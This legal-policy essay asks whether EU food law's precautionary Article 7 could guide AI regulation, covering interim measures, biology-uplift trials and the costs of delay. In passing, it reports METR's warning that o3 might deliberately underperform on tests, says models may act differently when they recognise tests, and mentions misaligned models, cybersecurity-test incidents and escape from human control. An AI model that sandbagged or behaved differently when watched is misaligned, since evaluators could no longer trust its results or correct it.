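The European Commission gained a faster power through its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluating general-purpose models and fining their providers. Under Article 5(3), the Commission may order interim measures against a provider, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page.

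The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. There must also be a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence, on first examination, points to a breach of the Act.

The Commission can therefore act before the damage occurs and before it has proved the breach. But it cannot act if the provider seems to have broken no rule. In the biological weapon example, the Commission could not use Article 5(3), however alarming the reports were. The gap may be smaller in practice, because providers of models with systemic risk have a duty to assess and mitigate those risks. A provider would probably breach that duty if it ignored credible reports, but not if it investigated them properly.

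The wording closely follows EU competition law, where the Commission can order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement. Such an order applies for a specified period, and the Commission may renew it. Article 5(3), by contrast, sets no period and requires no review. Providers do have procedural rights under general product law. If an authority acted urgently without hearing a company, it must hear the company afterwards and promptly review the measure. If that rule covers interim measures, the provider gets one early review, but no further reviews as the science develops.

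The Future of Life Institute supported the power to order interim measures when the Commission consulted on a draft. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) wrote for the institute that swift action against serious risk was in line with the precautionary principle. He was referring to the general principle, not to Article 7, and interim measures are only partly comparable to that article. Both allow early action, but Article 7 applies when the science is uncertain, while interim measures require an apparent breach.

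Uuk also wanted the regulation to confirm that interim measures could apply to models already on the market, and he called the restriction of these measures to the period before proceedings open "an arbitrary constraint". The final text omits the confirmation and keeps the restriction. The omission probably matters less, because the article mentions keeping a model off the market only as an example. The restriction could leave the Commission unable to use interim measures if a danger becomes urgent during a long investigation, although it could still request measures under Article 93 of the AI Act.

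### Review, evidence and advice

| | Article 7 | AI Act, Article 79 | AI Act, Article 82 | AI Act, Article 93 | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible harm to health, with persisting uncertainty | Reason to consider that a system presents a risk, then a finding of non-compliance | Finding that a compliant high-risk system presents a risk | Necessity; for mitigation, also serious and substantiated concern | Urgency due to a risk of serious damage |
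| Breach needed | No | Yes | No | Not for mitigation; unclear for withdrawal | Yes, prima facie |
| Measure | Any proportionate restriction | Correction, withdrawal, recall or ban | Whatever removes the risk | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Interim measures, including keeping a model off the market |
| Duration | Until better information allows a fuller assessment | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
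| Review | Within a reasonable period | Other states and the Commission may object | Commission checks the measure | None required | None required |
| Scientific adviser | EFSA, at EU level | None required | None required | Panel may alert; experts may evaluate | None required |

The AI powers are weakest on review. The Commission or other member states can check a national measure soon after an authority adopts it, but none of the AI provisions in the table requires anyone to review a restriction again when knowledge improves. A provider could still ask the Commission to lift a restriction, and the general case law requires EU institutions to adapt precautionary measures to new information, a duty that Article 7 includes in the legislation itself.

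AI law does more to produce the missing evidence, a task that Article 7 assigns to nobody. When the AI Office evaluates a model, the Commission can demand access to its source code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It can ask for any access that the provider's own employees have, and can order the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Uuk justifies such deep access with an example from 2025, when the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 model and warned that its tests could not reliably detect whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

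EU AI law separates science from politics less strictly than food law, in which EFSA is outside the Commission. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, evaluates general-purpose models, and the Commission decides whether to request a withdrawal. The Commission may, but need not, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and they must be independent of the providers.

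## Does the argument for copying Article 7 hold for AI?

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed Article 7 itself, rather than the general precautionary principle, as a model for AI law. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about whether the threat is real, but they argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it requires states to act without waiting for proof.

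### A power or a duty to act

Part of their support comes from EU court rulings. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the Court of First Instance said that precaution requires authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), about electronic cigarettes, the Court of Justice held that the EU legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information about potential risks from a relatively new product.

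Article 7 of the *General Food Law* provides only that measures "may be adopted". The judgments in *Artegodan* and *Pillbox 38* are also weaker support for a duty to regulate than their wording suggests, because in both cases companies were challenging existing restrictions. *Artegodan* annulled the restrictions and *Pillbox 38* upheld them, but neither judgment ordered an unwilling authority to regulate.

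Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker reading, in which precaution justifies restrictions without requiring them. That reading fits Article 7 better. If precaution were a duty, citizens could sue a government that ignored a warning, but they would probably rarely win, because EU judges intervene only against manifest errors.

The three professors also suggest that no AI product should reach the market until its potential harms are fully understood. That is a demand for pre-market authorisation, and a stricter one than food law makes. Someone who wanted to copy Article 7 could manage with a more modest argument, which needs four premises:

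1. Authorities can assess AI well enough to identify a possible harm.
2. Further research will reduce the uncertainty.
3. A provisional restriction protects people while it lasts, and authorities can lift it afterwards.
4. The cost of waiting is proportionate.

### Identifying a possible harm

Toxicologists can give animals more of a substance and see whether the damage grows. AI has no comparable relation between dose and response. The same model may be useless to someone without a laboratory but very useful to someone with one, and its effects also depend on its safeguards and the software around it. Developers design many of the tests of their models, and no agency outside the Commission does for AI what EFSA does for food.

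Harms to rights fit the scheme even less well. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital regulation is diverging from its precautionary roots because it relies increasingly on constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy, rather than on scientific evidence. If a program ranks older job applicants lower, a statistician can measure the gap, but more data will not settle how large a gap the law should tolerate. A literal copy of Article 7 would avoid this difficulty only because Article 7 covers just health.

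For dangers to health, though, the objection sets too high a standard. Neither the 2000 Communication nor the *Pfizer* judgment requires an authority to estimate a probability, and qualitative evidence can show that a harm is possible. Such evidence exists for biological weapons. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who used them "in ways that could support biological weapons development". In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. A court could hardly call a concern based on that finding purely hypothetical.

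The evidence that AI could cause extinction is weaker. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a survey measures how worried experts are, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that an assessor could examine. Critics have focused on this weakness, including the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which objected that a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks would make developers engage in "speculative fiction".

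Observed behaviour is a better starting point. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. An authority might cite such incidents to justify limiting a model's access to outside computer systems. The incidents would not justify a ban on advanced AI in general, because a restriction must match what the authority has assessed.

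### Whether research catches up

A provisional measure makes sense only if better information is likely to arrive. Researchers may not finish studying an AI model until after its developer has replaced it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced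 them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under the statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have done anything from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

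The trial did not show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues had expected far more participants to succeed, and with so few completions the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. A rough calculation from the internet group's success rate suggests that raising that chance to 90% would have required more than 400 people in each group. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

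Meanwhile, the models kept changing. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a more capable generation on 9 June 2026. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November.

By then the developer's own ratings were less reassuring than the trial. Anthropic had judged version 5.1 able to help with known weapons. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model was below a higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes tests of version 5.2 in which 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Yet no report from the tests scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,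 and Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agreed, but asked what score would have crossed it.

These ratings are compatible with the trial because they cover newer models and rest on different tests and a good deal of judgement. They do illustrate the objection, since the models in the best public experiment are more than a year old and the evidence on current ones comes mostly from the company that sells them.

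Unlike a plant extract, a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model does not show an ability during tests because it recognises them, repeating the tests will only make regulators more confident in a wrong result.

A defender of Article 7 can answer that some knowledge carries over from one model to the next. The trial by Hong and colleagues produced a procedure and a baseline that other researchers can reuse, and a regulator can study a safety filter without first determining everything the model can do. This argument works for narrow questions but much less well for broad ones, such as whether advanced AI could escape human control, where nobody has agreed what result would settle the matter. A provisional restriction that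 stayed in force until such a question was settled could last as long as the EU's hormone ban.

### Restrictions that come too late

Food inspectors can recall a supplement and destroy it. An order to withdraw a model's published weights would stop the developer from distributing them, but anyone who had already downloaded them could keep using the model, and many of those copies would be outside the EU. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have limited ability to contain AI because it "is code", which people can run wherever they have enough computing power.

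A restriction on open-weight models has to come before the weights are published. Lifting it is also final, because an authority that later changed its mind could not get the weights back. Article 7, however, assumes that authorities can correct a mistake in either direction.

Models that run only on a company's own servers are easier to control than food, because the company can change what the model will do for every user at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping harmless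 requests, but kept those on virology and toxicology. Anthropic did this voluntarily, two months after launch. A regulator applying Article 7 would hope for much the same sequence, with strict limits at first that are loosened once they prove too broad.

Harm may also arise during development, before any sale. Someone could steal a model's weights, or a developer could use the model to improve its successors faster than people can supervise the work. The General Food Law covers production as well as sale, so lawmakers copying Article 7 could likewise apply it to training and internal use.

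Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would start automatically and end on a fixed date, whereas a measure under Article 7 starts with a finding of possible harm and lasts until the evidence allows a fuller assessment.

A restriction on one model may achieve little if a similar one stays in use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's idea in a forecasting model of AI progress. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, because research continued with the previous AI model. The figure depends on the forecast's assumptions, but a measure under Article 7 that named a single product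 would have the same weakness. Other parts of Amodei's plan are closer to Article 7. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the plan would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and would give testers the power to block training.

### What waiting costs

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle threatens to forbid "regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Every option carries some risk, so a principle that prohibited every risky choice would leave a government with no options. If the government restricts an AI model, researchers may take longer to find a vaccine, and if it doesn't, somebody may use the model to make a weapon.

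Article 7 avoids that trap because it prohibits nothing and only permits measures, which Article 7(2) requires to be proportionate. It is less helpful when there are health risks on both sides, as with the vaccine and the weapon, because it does not explain how to compare them. The courts fill part of that gap by requiring the Commission to examine the consequences of acting and of waiting.

Sunstein also made an exception that is important for AI. As Druzin and colleagues point out, he accepted a large margin of safety against potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can assign, and asked regulators to choose the least costly way to achieve it. That position is close to Article 7(2), and critics of AI regulation who cite him against all precaution leave out this exception.

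Castro and McLaughlin made the economic objection in 2019 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. In passages that Druzin and colleagues quote, they warned that precautionary policies would limit innovation and discourage people from adopting AI, harming growth and social progress. They objected to barriers that they thought came from exaggerated fears, not to all regulation.

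Article 7(2) answers part of this by ruling out a ban where a milder measure would protect people equally well. But delay is unusually disruptive in AI. Fable 5 was the newest version of Fable for 84 days and Fable 5.1 for 69, so a three-month ban would have outlasted either period, whereas a food supplement can stay on sale for decades. Filters are much less disruptive. Anthropic expected those on Fable 5 to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, and an older model answered the blocked queries. Where filters work, a ban would be hard to call proportionate.

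The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that frameworks derived from precaution do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT, and recommends case-based rules for specific applications. Its main examples of precaution are drug approval and the AI Act's rules for whole classes of AI. Article 7 already works case by case, so this criticism largely does not apply to it. Rules for specific applications would also do little about biological weapons, because the danger comes from what the general model can do, and no company sells an application for making them.

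A remaining disagreement is about when to regulate. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues also quote, would postpone regulation aimed at preventing extinction until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that conclusive proof may arrive too late to be useful. McGinnis's approach is reasonable for dangers that give clear warning while there is still time to respond. For a danger that might not, there is a stronger case for acting early and for using measures light enough to keep in place for a long time.

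### A model that might help build a weapon

Suppose the EU had copied Article 7 into its AI law and given the Commission the power to use it. A developer plans to offer a new model through its own servers and publish the weights a month later. In a small trial, novices with the model completed a laboratory exercise twice as often as novices without it, but the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a fivefold increase. The developer has met all its obligations, so the Commission could not order interim measures under the present rules.

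Under the copied article, the Commission could act because an assessment of the available information had identified a possible harm to health but left uncertainty. It would then have to find the mildest sufficient measure. For the version on the developer's servers, that would probably be a filter on dangerous biology, with exceptions for vetted laboratories. The Commission could also order the developer to withhold the weights, because people who have them can remove the safeguards. It could justify blocking the whole model only if testers found that users could easily get round the filter.

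The order should specify what evidence would end it. The Commission might lift the restriction if a larger trial ruled out more than, say, a 1.5-fold increase in novices' success. If the trial showed that the model gave serious help, the uncertainty would be gone and the Commission would need a permanent restriction under ordinary risk management.

The procedure becomes hard to apply here. Toxicologists cannot supply the figure of 1.5, because it depends on the chosen level of protection, and the AI Act does not specify how much additional risk of a biological attack the public should accept in return for AI's benefits. A 50% increase may seem tolerable if few novices try and nearly all of them fail, but far less so if one success could kill millions.

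No one would have to run the larger trial, either. The developer has the money and the model, but it also has an interest in the result. A public laboratory would need hundreds of volunteers and several months.

By the time the results arrived, the developer would probably have a stronger model, and a reassuring trial of the old one would not show that the new one was safe. If the Commission's order covered only the old model, the developer could avoid it by releasing the new one. If the order covered every future model with similar abilities, it would restrict products that nobody had assessed, which was the weakness of Germany's ban on amino acids.
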